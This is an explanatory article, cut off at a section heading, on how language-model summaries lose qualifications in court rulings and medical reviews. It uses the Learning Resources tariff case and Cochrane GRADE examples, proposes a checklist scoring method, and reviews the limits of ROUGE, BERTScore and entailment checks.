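# Whether language model summaries keep the qualifications of legal and scientific findings

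## What qualifications are and how a summary loses them

A qualification is anything in a legal or scientific text that limits a finding. A court may rule for one defendant and leave the law standing for everyone else. A trial may show that a drug helps adults over sixty but not test it on anyone younger. People who read only a summary depend on it to include these limits, and language models now often write the summaries. A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Given a document and a request to summarize it, the model generates new sentences one word or fragment at a time, so a "may" or an "only" in the original appears in the summary only if the model generates it.

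Qualifications come in several kinds. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may" or "suggests". A scope limit states the people, dose, period, place, facts or legal question to which a finding applies. A condition or exception makes the finding depend on something else. Disagreement can be between judges or between the results of studies. A null result is a failure to find an effect or to establish a point, which is weaker than proof of the opposite. Certainty of evidence is reviewers' rating of how much readers can trust a body of studies.

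The legal hedge below comes from the law firm Weil's *SCOTUS Term in Review* (2025). The other legal examples come from Bomboy's *The Supreme Court in Review* (2026), a survey of the US Supreme Court's latest term. The medical examples come from sample tables for writers of medical reviews in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024).

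| Kind | In a court ruling | In a medical review |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Injunctions that block a policy for everyone "likely exceed" the power of federal courts | Probiotics "may decrease" diarrhoea in children over five who are taking antibiotics |
| Scope limit | The government could not prosecute one man, Mr. Hemani, under a ban on gun possession by drug users | Compression stockings, for people on flights of more than six hours |
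| Condition or exception | Courts cannot review the end of protected status for Syrian and Haitian immigrants if the challengers raise only non-constitutional claims | Stockings must fit; one that is too tight could raise the risk of a clot |
| Disagreement | By 5 to 4, the Court let Mississippi count ballots that arrive up to five days after election day, given a postmark by that day | Trials differed considerably on how far probiotics shorten diarrhoea |
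| Null result | The government did not show that its arguments for removing a Federal Reserve governor were likely to succeed | Probiotics may make little or no difference to the number of stools per day |
| Certainty of evidence | The ruling on the Federal Reserve governor leaves a lower court's order in place only until the litigation ends | Reviewers rated the evidence that stockings reduce swelling as low |

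The legal entry in the last row is only an analogue, because courts do not grade certainty on a scale. An interim ruling is provisional, somewhat as a low-rated finding is. One sentence often contains several kinds of qualification. For example, the sentence about probiotics and older children contains a hedge and two scope limits (age and antibiotics), and the certainty of the finding it reports was rated low.

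### The parts of a court ruling

Appeal judges vote, and when they disagree about the outcome, the reasons or both, the ruling is a split decision. Split decisions are common. Only 42% of the Supreme Court cases argued and decided in the 2024–25 term were unanimous, according to a count by the scholar Adam Feldman reported in The Washington Times (2025).

The glossary in U.S. Courts' *Grove City College v. Bell* defines a majority opinion as one that supports the court's judgment (the result of the case) and has the votes of most of the judges hearing it. A concurring opinion supports the same result for other reasons, and a dissenting opinion disagrees with the result. When most of the judges agree on who wins but no majority agrees on why, the leading opinion on the winning side is only a plurality. In 1977, the Supreme Court told lower courts to treat the "narrowest grounds" among the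 winning opinions as the rule of such a case. *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority* (Williams, 2022) describes six rival approaches to the problem and finds that the instruction has produced mostly confusion. Cases decided entirely this way are rare (Williams cites a count of 3.4% of the Court's decisions from 1953 to 2006), but one part of an opinion can also have the support of only a plurality while other parts have a majority.

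In the Supreme Court of the United States' *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), for example, one main strand of the reasoning had fewer votes than the outcome. Six justices held that the text of a 1977 emergency-powers law does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, and three dissented. Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president who claims extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary.

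A decision's holding is the legal rule it establishes, which lower courts must follow. A dictum (plural dicta) is a remark that the decision did not need. According to *Holding versus Dicta*, such remarks have no formal value as precedent, though they can still influence how later courts read the law. Tyler (2023) explains in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* that most courts count a statement as a holding only if the outcome required it, while several state courts and one federal appeals court count any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. The same sentence can therefore be a holding in one court and a dictum in another, so anyone checking a summary has to know which definition applies.

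A remand sends a case back to a lower court. It does not always mean that the higher court decided every issue, as Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Remand* points out. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court decided two cases together. In one, it affirmed the judgment against the tariffs. In the other, which two small businesses had brought and were winning, it vacated (cancelled) the judgment and remanded with instructions to dismiss for lack of jurisdiction. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (Jillson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records in its case history that the trial court did so in April 2026. A summary could truthfully state that "the Supreme Court threw out a ruling in favor of two small businesses that challenged the tariffs," but most people who read that sentence alone would believe that the tariffs had survived.

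### How reviewers express certainty

A randomized trial assigns participants to treatments by chance, so the groups should differ systematically only in the treatment. A systematic review collects the studies on a question by a stated method and draws their results together. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of health care, rates evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

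GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so one review can contain several ratings. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from other studies usually starts at low, because without random assignment the groups may differ from the outset. Schünemann and colleagues list five reasons for moving a rating down:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
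- inconsistency between the results
- indirectness, where the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision, where the data are too few to pin the effect down
- publication bias, where unwelcome results never appeared in print

Each reason usually lowers the certainty rating by one level. According to the training slides in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), the top rating means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. A moderate rating means they think it is probably close but could be substantially different.

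*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019), written after workshops and a survey, sets out the wording that many reviewers use for these ratings. A treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the reviewer writes that the evidence is very uncertain. A summary that drops the word "may" therefore raises a finding two levels, from low certainty to high. But the words are less precise than the ratings. Some survey respondents objected that readers could take "may" to mean "may or may not", and more than half rejected "suggests" as a marker of low certainty, although the final guidance kept it.

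Null results also need care. Suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 4.2. Because the interval includes zero, a hurried writer might report "no effect". If patients would notice a gain of one point and the evidence is of low certainty, Santesso and colleagues would advise the reviewer to write that the treatment may increase quality of life. If the estimated gain were 0.3 points with a similar interval, the reviewer would write that the treatment "may have little to no effect".

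### Four ways of losing a qualification

One example of a qualified finding is that probiotics may decrease diarrhoea in children over five who are taking antibiotics. In the four trials behind it, 11.2% of children not given probiotics had diarrhoea, compared with about 9% of those given them. The confidence interval for the difference ran from a decrease of 5.3 percentage points to an increase of 2.4.

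Deletion removes the qualification and leaves the rest, as in "Probiotics decrease diarrhoea in children over five who are taking antibiotics." A legal example is a report that the Court let Mississippi's ballot law stand, with no mention of the vote.

A summary weakens a qualification when it keeps it but makes it limit the finding less. For example, "may" becomes "probably", which indicates the next higher level of certainty under the GRADE convention, or a 5 to 4 ruling becomes a ruling "over some dissent". A reviewer who checks only for a hedge or a mention of dissent will pass both.

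In replacement, a broader claim takes the place of the limited one, as in "Probiotics prevent diarrhoea." This version drops the children, their ages and the antibiotics, leaving a generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, point out that a generic such as "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. Their experiments found that most of the models they tested broadened scientific conclusions. They call a summary's claim an overgeneralization when it is broader than the claim in the source, and they count two other changes alongside generics. The first is a shift from past to present tense, which turns what happened to a sample into what happens in general, and the second is a shift from description to advice, from "patients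 improved" to "doctors should prescribe". A summary could broaden the *Hemani* ruling in the same way, since "drug users may own guns" is far wider than a decision about one man's prosecution.

Separation is harder to spot, because the qualification is still somewhere in the summary. A summary might open with "Probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children" and close, four paragraphs later, with "some of the evidence was of low certainty". The reader cannot tell which findings the warning applies to. The certainty rating for children under five was moderate.

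Human writers also lose qualifications when they summarize. Bomboy correctly gives the tariff vote as 6 to 3, then quotes a passage from Roberts's "majority opinion" that calls the government's reading a "transformative expansion" of presidential authority. The vote count and the quotation are both accurate, but together they attribute the passage's argument to all six justices in the majority. According to the Court's syllabus, only three of them supported that part of the opinion.

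### Faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything a summary says. Coverage is the degree to which the summary includes what matters in the source. A summary can do well on one and badly on the other. "The court upheld the law" is a faithful summary of a 5 to 4 ruling, but its coverage is poor because it omits that one vote decided the case. If researchers concluded that a drug may work, the summary "The drug works" is unfaithful.

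One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A full account of a 5 to 4 ruling upholding a law entails that the court upheld the law, but "the drug may work" does not entail "the drug works". Deleting a qualification can therefore cause two kinds of failure. Removing a word that is part of the claim, such as "may", changes the claim, and a comparison with the source can reveal the change. Removing separate information about the claim, such as a vote count, leaves every remaining sentence true, so only someone who knows what the source contained will notice the omission.

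A gap in a summary's coverage can have the same effect on readers as an unsupported claim. Santesso and colleagues describe a review of programs that waived fees for cataract surgery. Uptake nearly doubled (a risk ratio of 1.94), but the confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 3.31 and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. A summary that reports the increase and omits the rating may get every number right, but readers could conclude that waiving fees does increase uptake, when the reviewers were unsure.

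A faithful summary will also repeat any overstatement in its source. Peters and Chin-Yee took the original text as their standard and did not ask whether its own generalizations were warranted. In a study of 2,337 Cochrane reviews, *Beyond statistical significance* identified 139 cases in which reviewers stressed a meaningful difference in a statistically non-significant result. In about a quarter of these cases, the reviewers asserted the benefit or harm without acknowledging the uncertainty.

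Summaries have to leave things out, so omission is not a fault in itself. Cochrane limits its summary tables to seven outcomes and tells authors to leave out the less important ones. Too many qualifications can also confuse readers. When Santesso and colleagues tested wordings that described an effect as small, possible and perhaps unimportant all at once, 45 to 50% of respondents found them unacceptable, and some said the number of qualifying words was confusing. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalization is an essential part of science, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. Still, they hold that when a user asks only for a summary, any change in the breadth of a claim is a fault. That rule is easy to apply, but it treats a harmless change of tense the same way as the loss of an age limit.

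An omission from a summary matters if it changes what a reader may conclude. In the nine trials of flight stockings, with 2,821 participants, nobody developed a deep vein clot that caused symptoms. The trials gave good evidence that stockings cut symptomless clots to about a tenth. A summary for travelers can leave out that some trials used firmer stockings than others, but if it omits the word "symptomless", they will believe that the trials showed protection against clots that make people ill. A pharmacist deciding which stockings to stock might need the firmness figures most.

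## Listing the qualifications in a source and scoring a summary against the list

A reviewer can look for lost qualifications in five steps, starting from the source:

1. List the qualifications in the source before reading the summary.
2. Decide which of them are essential for the people who will read the summary.
3. Have two people, working separately, mark each qualification as kept, weakened, lost or reversed.
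4. Measure how far the two people agree, then settle their disagreements.
5. Divide the number of qualifications kept by the number listed.

The last step gives the kept share. It is simple to compute and readers can check it against the list, though it is not a standard measure. GAVEL, a test of summaries of long legal case files, also uses checklists.

### Making the list

Reviewers who read the summary first may search the source only for what the summary mentioned. If a summary reads "the drug helped young people with diabetes", they will look for the age group and the disease, find both, and perhaps miss that the trial lasted only 26 weeks.

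Each entry on the list should contain one qualification that a summary could omit while keeping the others, along with the finding it limits and its place in the source. "Youths with type 2 diabetes" makes two entries, because a summary can mention the disease and leave out the age. Two people should make separate lists and merge them. If the first person lists ten qualifications and the second lists eight, with seven in common, the merged list has eleven entries. The first person missed one of these and the second missed three.

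Some hedges do not belong on the list, especially when the source is a recording of someone talking. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with compressed versions. Compression tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal hedges increased by a smaller amount. The pattern varied with the design of the input. A simple count of hedge words would show a large loss, but much of what was lost was probably hesitation. A good way to decide whether to list a hedge is to ask which finding it limits.

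An entry is essential if a reader who never saw it could reach a conclusion that the source does not support, so the list should state who the reader is. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect unsupported statements by language models, applies a similar test when it creates texts that are easy to summarize badly. It requires claims important enough that dropping the qualifier changes the meaning, as when "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". Reviewers should decide which entries are essential before they see the summary. Otherwise, a reviewer who likes the summary may decide that whatever it left out was minor.

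### Marking the summary

An entry is kept if someone who read only the summary would understand the same limit, whatever the wording. It is weakened if the summary makes the limit looser or puts it so far from its finding that the reader could not connect the two. It is lost if the summary does not mention it, and reversed if the summary states or implies the opposite. A summary that replaces a narrow claim with a broad one usually fails to keep several entries.

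A scorer can easily mistake a reworded comparison for a reversed finding. In one abstract that Peters and Chin-Yee used, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots that caused symptoms within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. A model's summary concluded that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing such clots. The summary names the drugs in the opposite order but makes the same comparison. It omits the 90-day limit, which is on the list of qualifications.

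Annotators should highlight the words in the summary that justify each mark, so that they can later see whether they disagreed about the summary or about the list entry. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), four annotators decided whether particular steps of an inference were present in a summary passage and highlighted the supporting words.

The percentage of entries on which two people agree can be high simply because most of the answers are the same. Suppose two people each mark 100 entries, taken from many summaries, and each marks 93 of them as kept. They agree on 90 entries, 88 that both call kept and 2 that both call not kept. But two people who handed out 93 "kept" marks at random would agree on about 87. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

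κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The low figure is fair, because at least one of the two people marked 12 entries as not kept, and they agreed on only 2 of those. Rare losses are exactly what the test is looking for.

In *Unpredictable But Expected*, kappa averaged 0.78 between pairs of people and 0.79 between people and the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Those annotators only had to decide whether something was present. Choosing among four marks leaves more room for disagreement, so a team starting out should probably expect a lower kappa. A version called weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "kept" and "reversed" as worse than one between "kept" and "weakened". A team should calculate either version before the annotators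 discuss their marks. After the discussion, a third person can settle any remaining disagreements.

### A drug trial

Peters and Chin-Yee give an example from their tests of language models on scientific texts. The source, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than placebo at improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. The drug had no effect on body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

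The list for the conclusion has nine entries. The column of essentials is based on the needs of a doctor who wants to know what the drug does and will look up the dose elsewhere.

| Qualification in the source | Essential? | In the model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The participants were youths | Yes | Kept |
| They had type 2 diabetes | Yes | Kept |
| The benefit was in blood sugar control | Yes | Kept |
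| The comparison was with placebo | Yes | Lost |
| The result covers 26 weeks | Yes | Lost |
| There was no effect on BMI | Yes | Lost |
| The dose was 0.75 or 1.5 mg | No | Lost |
| Participants took it once a week | No | Lost |
| Some also took metformin or basal insulin and some did not | No | Lost |

The sentence keeps three of the nine entries on the list, or 33%, and three of the six essential ones. The BMI result is essential because dulaglutide is in the same drug class as semaglutide, which many people take to lose weight, and a doctor could assume that dulaglutide also reduced weight in this study. The score covers only the sentence that Peters and Chin-Yee quote. If the model gave the 26 weeks in a neighboring sentence, the whole summary would score higher.

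The model also added a claim about safety that is not in the trial's conclusion, and it changed "was" to "is". Its phrase "treatment option" moves toward advice. Peters and Chin-Yee classify almost the same phrase, in another model's summary of a study of blocked leg arteries, as a shift from description to recommendation.

The kept share does not measure additions, so reviewers need to count them separately. That count should include added qualifications as well as added claims, or a model could score well by hedging everything. Recent models add qualifications that have no basis in the source. In a test reported in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), researchers removed only these qualifications from 144 rewrites that GPT and Opus models had made of research papers. AI reviewers then scored the rewrites an average of 0.82 points lower on a 10-point scale that started at 1. The cuts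 also shortened the text by 17 to 23%, which may account for part of the drop, but the result is still a reason not to let a model grade summaries for caution alone.

The score also depends on how finely the reviewer divides the source. If the dose and the weekly schedule were one entry, the same sentence would score 3 out of 8, or 38%. If "youths with type 2 diabetes" were one entry as well, it would score 2 out of 7, or 29%. The percentages are therefore comparable only between summaries scored against the same list, so 33% on this trial can't be meaningfully compared with 50% on a court ruling.

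#### Length limits and weights

The quoted sentence has 18 words, which is enough to keep all six essential entries. Another 18-word sentence keeps them: "Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide beat placebo on blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes, without affecting BMI." It scores 6 out of 9, or 67%. The model's sentence used that space for "effective and safe treatment option" instead.

A length limit excuses leaving out the dose, the schedule and the other treatments, which are not essential for this reader, but not an essential qualification of a claim that the summary makes. If a finding and its essential qualifications don't fit, the writer can report fewer findings. Reviewers can check whether a length limit is too tight by trying to write an acceptable summary within it. They should still use the full list as the denominator of the score, because the reader misses the same information whatever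 the reason for the omission. When they compare models, they should give each the same length limit.

The kept share gives every entry the same weight, so a summary that loses essential entries can outscore one that keeps them all. Suppose a third summary keeps seven of the nine entries but loses the 26 weeks and the BMI result, both essential. It scores 78%, ahead of the 18-word rewrite at 67%, which keeps all six essential entries. If essential entries count double, the third summary scores 73% and the rewrite 80%. But there is no good reason to choose double over triple, and people who see only the final percentage cannot tell how much of it comes from the weights. It is better to use equal weights and report the essential entries separately, as in "6 of 9 kept, including all 6 essential".

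### The votes in the tariff ruling

For a court ruling, the list has to include which judges joined each part. Several published accounts are wrong or unclear about this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the 2026 case on tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). According to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, Chief Justice Roberts was "writing for the majority" when he found that the government had violated the major questions doctrine. May (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*, lists the case as one in which the Court used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* names the three justices who signed the relevant section but still calls it part of "the majority opinion". By contrast, The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff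 Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps, with only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joining Roberts on the doctrine.

The last paragraph of the syllabus, the summary that U.S. Supreme Court staff attach to an opinion, records the vote on each part of Roberts's opinion.

| Part | Subject | Justices in support |
|---|---|---|
| I | The tariffs and the history of the lawsuits | 6 |
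| II-A-1 | The Constitution gives the taxing power, including tariffs, to Congress | 6 |
| II-A-2 | The major questions doctrine | 3 |
| II-B | The words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA do not cover tariffs | 6 |
| III | Conclusion and orders to the lower courts | 3 |

The other three justices in the majority did not join Parts II-A-2 and III, according to a footnote on the first page of the opinion.

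Searching for the words "we hold" can mislead a reader about how many justices support a holding. The sentence "we hold that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs" is in Part III, which has only three votes because it repeats the demand for clear authorization from Congress. The holding itself has six votes, because in Part II-B, as printed by the Supreme Court of the United States, six justices ask whether the power to regulate importation includes the power to impose tariffs, and answer, "It does not."

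The same part sets limits on the ruling. The six justices decline to define what else a president may do to regulate imports under IEEPA, saying that any answer would be dicta. Justice Kavanaugh suggested in dissent that the president could impose most of the tariffs under other laws. In a footnote, the majority refuses to speculate about that.

The justices disagreed even about what the six-vote part means. Gorsuch wrote that Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson had joined a section, meaning Part II-B, that applies the major questions doctrine. Kagan denied this and said she had read the statute in the ordinary way. A list entry such as "only three justices joined the section on the doctrine" avoids this argument, since nobody disputes who joined which section.

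### The Marks rule

Under the Marks rule, named after *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts are supposed to follow the winning side's "narrowest grounds" only if no single explanation of the result has the support of five justices.

The controlling explanation for a Supreme Court decision may not be the one with the most support, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) points out. Suppose five justices strike down a city's ban on yard signs. Four think a city may never ban yard signs, and the fifth thinks only that this ban is invalid because it has no exception for political signs. Under the Marks rule, the fifth justice's position is the holding, so a city could try again with a ban that includes the exception.

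The rule is easy to apply in that example because anyone who accepts the broad position must also accept the narrow result. But suppose the fifth justice voted against the ban because the city council had failed to hold a required hearing. Accepting either reason does not require accepting the other, so "narrowest" has no obvious meaning. Some courts hold that the Marks rule then does not apply, and that the case sets either no precedent or a precedent only for its exact facts. Others look for the justice whose vote was decisive, or count votes on each legal issue separately.

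Williams traces the confusion to a disagreement about why lower courts should follow precedent. One view is that a precedent is whatever explains the result of the earlier case. Another is that lower courts should predict what the Supreme Court would do next, and a third is that any legal rule with majority support binds them. These views usually lead to the same answer, but often not in fractured cases. In 2010 one federal appeals court found that other appeals courts had read a single fractured ruling in four different ways, and it rejected all four in favor of a fifth. The Supreme Court could have clarified the Marks rule in *Hughes v. United States* (2018), where two of the three questions were about it, but it decided the case on the remaining question. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the justices split three ways on the status of an old fractured decision.

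None of this affects the main result of the tariff case. Six justices agreed on the reading of IEEPA in Part II-B, so a majority supports one explanation of the result and the Marks rule does not apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) concludes that only the parts joined by six justices are the opinion of the Court, and that nothing else in the seven opinions is binding precedent. Notice & Comment adds up remarks from several opinions and concludes that at least five justices see the major questions doctrine as a guide to a law's best meaning, not as a special hurdle for the government. That conclusion may be a good prediction of future votes, but a summary that presented it as a holding would be wrong.

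### Is the three-justice part dictum?

Alexander (2026), in *Using AI to parse the logic of a legal opinion*, a column for the legal newspaper Daily Journal, reported uploading all 170 pages of the tariff ruling to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asking for summaries, formal arguments, assumptions and fallacies. The model produced 18 pages in two minutes. It divided the majority's reasoning into a constitutional layer, a major questions layer that only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett supported, and a layer about the text of the statute. Alexander wrote that this description instantly shows that the major questions layer is dictum, because the majority opinion also needs the constitutional and textual analysis.

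He is right that lower courts do not have to follow that section, but the reason, as the Congressional Research Service explains, is that it did not get a majority. His own reason does not work, since a ground for a decision does not become a side remark just because the opinion contains other grounds. The doctrine was a reason for the votes of the three justices who relied on it, and Gorsuch described the principal opinion as rejecting the president's argument by applying it.

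"A three-justice section that does not bind lower courts" is a safer description of the major questions section than "dictum". "Dictum" is defensible under the strict definition of a holding, which covers only what the outcome required, because Part II-B was enough to decide the case, as Kagan argued. But some courts count any express ruling on an issue as a holding. If all six justices had joined the section, those courts would have to treat the doctrine as a holding, even though Part II-B would still have been enough. The section's status in those courts therefore depends on the number of votes. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, uses the word "plurality", which also indicates that there was no majority.

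A lawyer who reads that the doctrine was dictum could believe that the Court as a whole endorsed it in passing. But Alexander names the three justices, so his readers can work out the true position. A scorer would record that his column keeps the qualification about the vote but weakens the one about the section's legal status.

The model made a less visible error in its first formal argument, which it attributed to all six justices. The argument begins with the premise that Congress can delegate a power only in clear and express language. That is close to the major questions doctrine, which three of the six declined to apply, as the model correctly reported elsewhere. In Part II-B the six justices made the more modest point that Congress has always mentioned tariffs when it meant to allow them, so it probably would have mentioned them in IEEPA. Alexander quotes the premise without objection.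 He did check the model's points against the opinions, but he warns that he would need to spend longer checking them before relying on them in a legal brief.

### Two summaries of the ruling

The two summaries below each have 36 words. The poor one reads: "By 6 to 3, the Supreme Court held that the president cannot impose tariffs without clear authorization from Congress. Applying the major questions doctrine, the majority struck down President Trump's sweeping tariffs on most foreign goods."

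The good summary reads: "By 6 to 3, the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, without ruling on tariffs under other laws. Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine."

Two of the six entries on the list are essential for a lawyer who wants to know what the ruling means for other disputes about presidential power.

| Qualification in the ruling | Essential? | Poor summary | Good summary |
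|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns IEEPA and does not decide whether other laws allow the tariffs | Yes | Lost | Kept |
| Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine | Yes | Reversed | Kept |
| The vote was 6 to 3 | No | Kept | Kept |
| It does not decide what other import controls IEEPA allows | No | Lost | Lost |
| It does not decide whether presidents have a tariff power of their own in wartime | No | Lost | Lost |
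| The Court affirmed one judgment and vacated the other for lack of jurisdiction | No | Lost | Lost |

The poor summary keeps 1 of 6 entries (17%) and neither of the two essential ones. The good summary keeps 3 of 6 (50%), including both essential ones. A score of 50% may understate how good that summary is, so the results need a separate line for the essential entries.

The fourth entry states what the Court left undecided, which makes it easier to score than "the ruling is only about tariffs" would be. With the second wording, one annotator could mark the poor summary as keeping the entry, because that summary mentions no other import controls, while another could mark the entry as lost.

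Which entries are essential depends on the reader. An importer who wants to challenge a tariff has to know which court can hear the case, and the Supreme Court vacated one of the judgments because the lawsuit belonged in the Court of International Trade. The last entry is therefore essential for the importer, and the good summary fails when scored for that reader.

### How many summaries to score

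A team that scores a sample of summaries wants to know how often the model loses something essential in general. Suppose 30 summaries out of 100 lose at least one essential qualification. The best estimate of the model's rate is 30%, but another 100 summaries would probably give a somewhat different number. The simplest 95% confidence interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

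With p = 0.3 and n = 100, this gives 0.30 ± 0.09, or 21% to 39%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and rates near zero, gives about 22% to 40%. Larger samples narrow the range slowly.

| Summaries scored | Summaries that lose an essential qualification | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 4% |

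As the last row shows, even a model with a perfect record on 100 summaries could be losing something essential in one summary out of 30.

These intervals assume that the summaries are independent of one another. Ten summaries of each of ten rulings are not independent, because a ruling with a confusing vote will cause repeated errors. If the results for the same ruling have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 summaries carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 16% to 49%. It is usually better to score one summary each of many sources than many summaries of a few.

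Comparing models takes even more data. If one model loses an essential qualification in 30 of 100 summaries and another does so in 20 of a separate 100, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the second model may be no better. Giving both models the same sources and comparing them source by source usually narrows the interval, because differences in difficulty between sources then affect both models alike.

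## What automatic faithfulness checks catch and miss

Listing qualifications by hand takes time, so most teams use programs instead. Some programs compare the summary with one that a person wrote (a reference summary), and others check whether the source supports each claim in the summary. Checking each claim can miss a qualification that the summary leaves out, because the summary contains no claim about it to check.

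The examples below mostly use a made-up source of two sentences: "The drug reduced pain. The certainty of this evidence is very low."

### Word overlap and embeddings

ROUGE, an old and still common measure, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. In its simplest version, precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. The F1 score combines them:

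F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference repeats both sentences of the source, which have 12 words. The summary "The drug reduced pain" has four words, all in the reference, so its precision is 4/4, its recall is 4/12 and its F1 is 0.50. The summary "The drug reduced pain. The certainty of this evidence is very high" shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.92, although it reverses the certainty rating. ROUGE-L, a version that uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, gives the same two scores.

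The short summary gets a lower ROUGE score for leaving out the certainty rating, but leaving out any other eight words would also lower the score. The score also depends on the reference summary, so if that left out the rating too, the short summary would score a perfect 1. In CaseSumm, a test on Supreme Court opinions, the summaries with the best automatic scores were not the ones human experts rated best.

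BERTScore is meant to match words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbors, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The program pairs each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. To get recall, it pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the summary and averages again. "Medicine" nearly matches "drug", which ROUGE would count as a miss. But "high" and "low" also tend to have similar embeddings, because they occur in the same kinds of sentences.

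Another method, which takes less compute, represents the source and the summary as one embedding each and compares them. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested one such model, FOF-80M, whose training was meant to make it ignore style and respond to facts. Human experts gave a summary of one football story 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article. The untrained version of the model scored their similarity at 0.91, but FOF-80M scored it at 0.45 because the summary omitted some details. Experts gave a summary of another story only 2 out of 5 because it had the right names but garbled a claim about drug use. FOF-80M scored it at 0.89. The training had made the model sensitive to omissions, but its score would drop whether a summary left out a certainty rating or an anecdote, and might not drop if the summary made a false claim about the right people.

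### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a common way to score summaries with one. The program compares each sentence of the summary with the entire source and labels it as entailed or not. The faithfulness score is then

faithfulness = entailed sentences / all sentences in the summary

The table compares this score with the kept share, assuming an entailment model that makes no mistakes. The last row uses the nine-entry list for the dulaglutide trial.

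| Source | Summary | Faithfulness | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced pain. The certainty of this evidence is very low. | The drug reduced pain. | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% |
| The drug reduced pain. The certainty of this evidence is very low. | The drug reduced pain, but the evidence is very uncertain. It is also cheap. | 1/2 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% |
| The drug may reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. | 0/1 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% |
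| The seller is liable if warned of the defect. | The seller is liable for the defect. | 0/1 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% |
| The conclusion of the dulaglutide trial | Dulaglutide beat placebo on blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. | 1/1 = 100% | 4/9 = 44% |

The top row shows the central weakness of entailment checks. The summary passes because it copies a sentence from the source, even though it leaves out that the reviewers had almost no confidence in the result. The check does catch a summary that drops the hedge from "may reduce" or the condition from "liable if warned", because those qualifications are part of the claim itself.

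The source in the top row arguably does not support the summary. "The drug reduced pain" could mean that pain scores fell in the trial, which the source reports, or that the drug works, which the reviewers doubted. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators follow a decision tree and mark a sentence as ambiguous if different readings of it lead to different labels. A yes-or-no entailment score cannot mark ambiguity, so the sentence will probably pass.

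The score is also an average over sentences, so a ten-sentence summary that changes "may" to "does" in one sentence can still score 90%, even if that sentence states the main finding.

Entailment models make mistakes, and what they catch depends partly on the errors in their training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, trained a small language model to find unsupported statements, using 18,453 examples generated by other models. To create bad summaries, their program swapped one detail for another ("red rose" became "pink rose") or made a figure vague ("3,900 people" became "nearly 4,000 people"). It had no step that deliberately dropped a "may" or an "if". A detector trained this way may still notice a missing hedge, but this would need to be tested.

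### Splitting a summary into single facts

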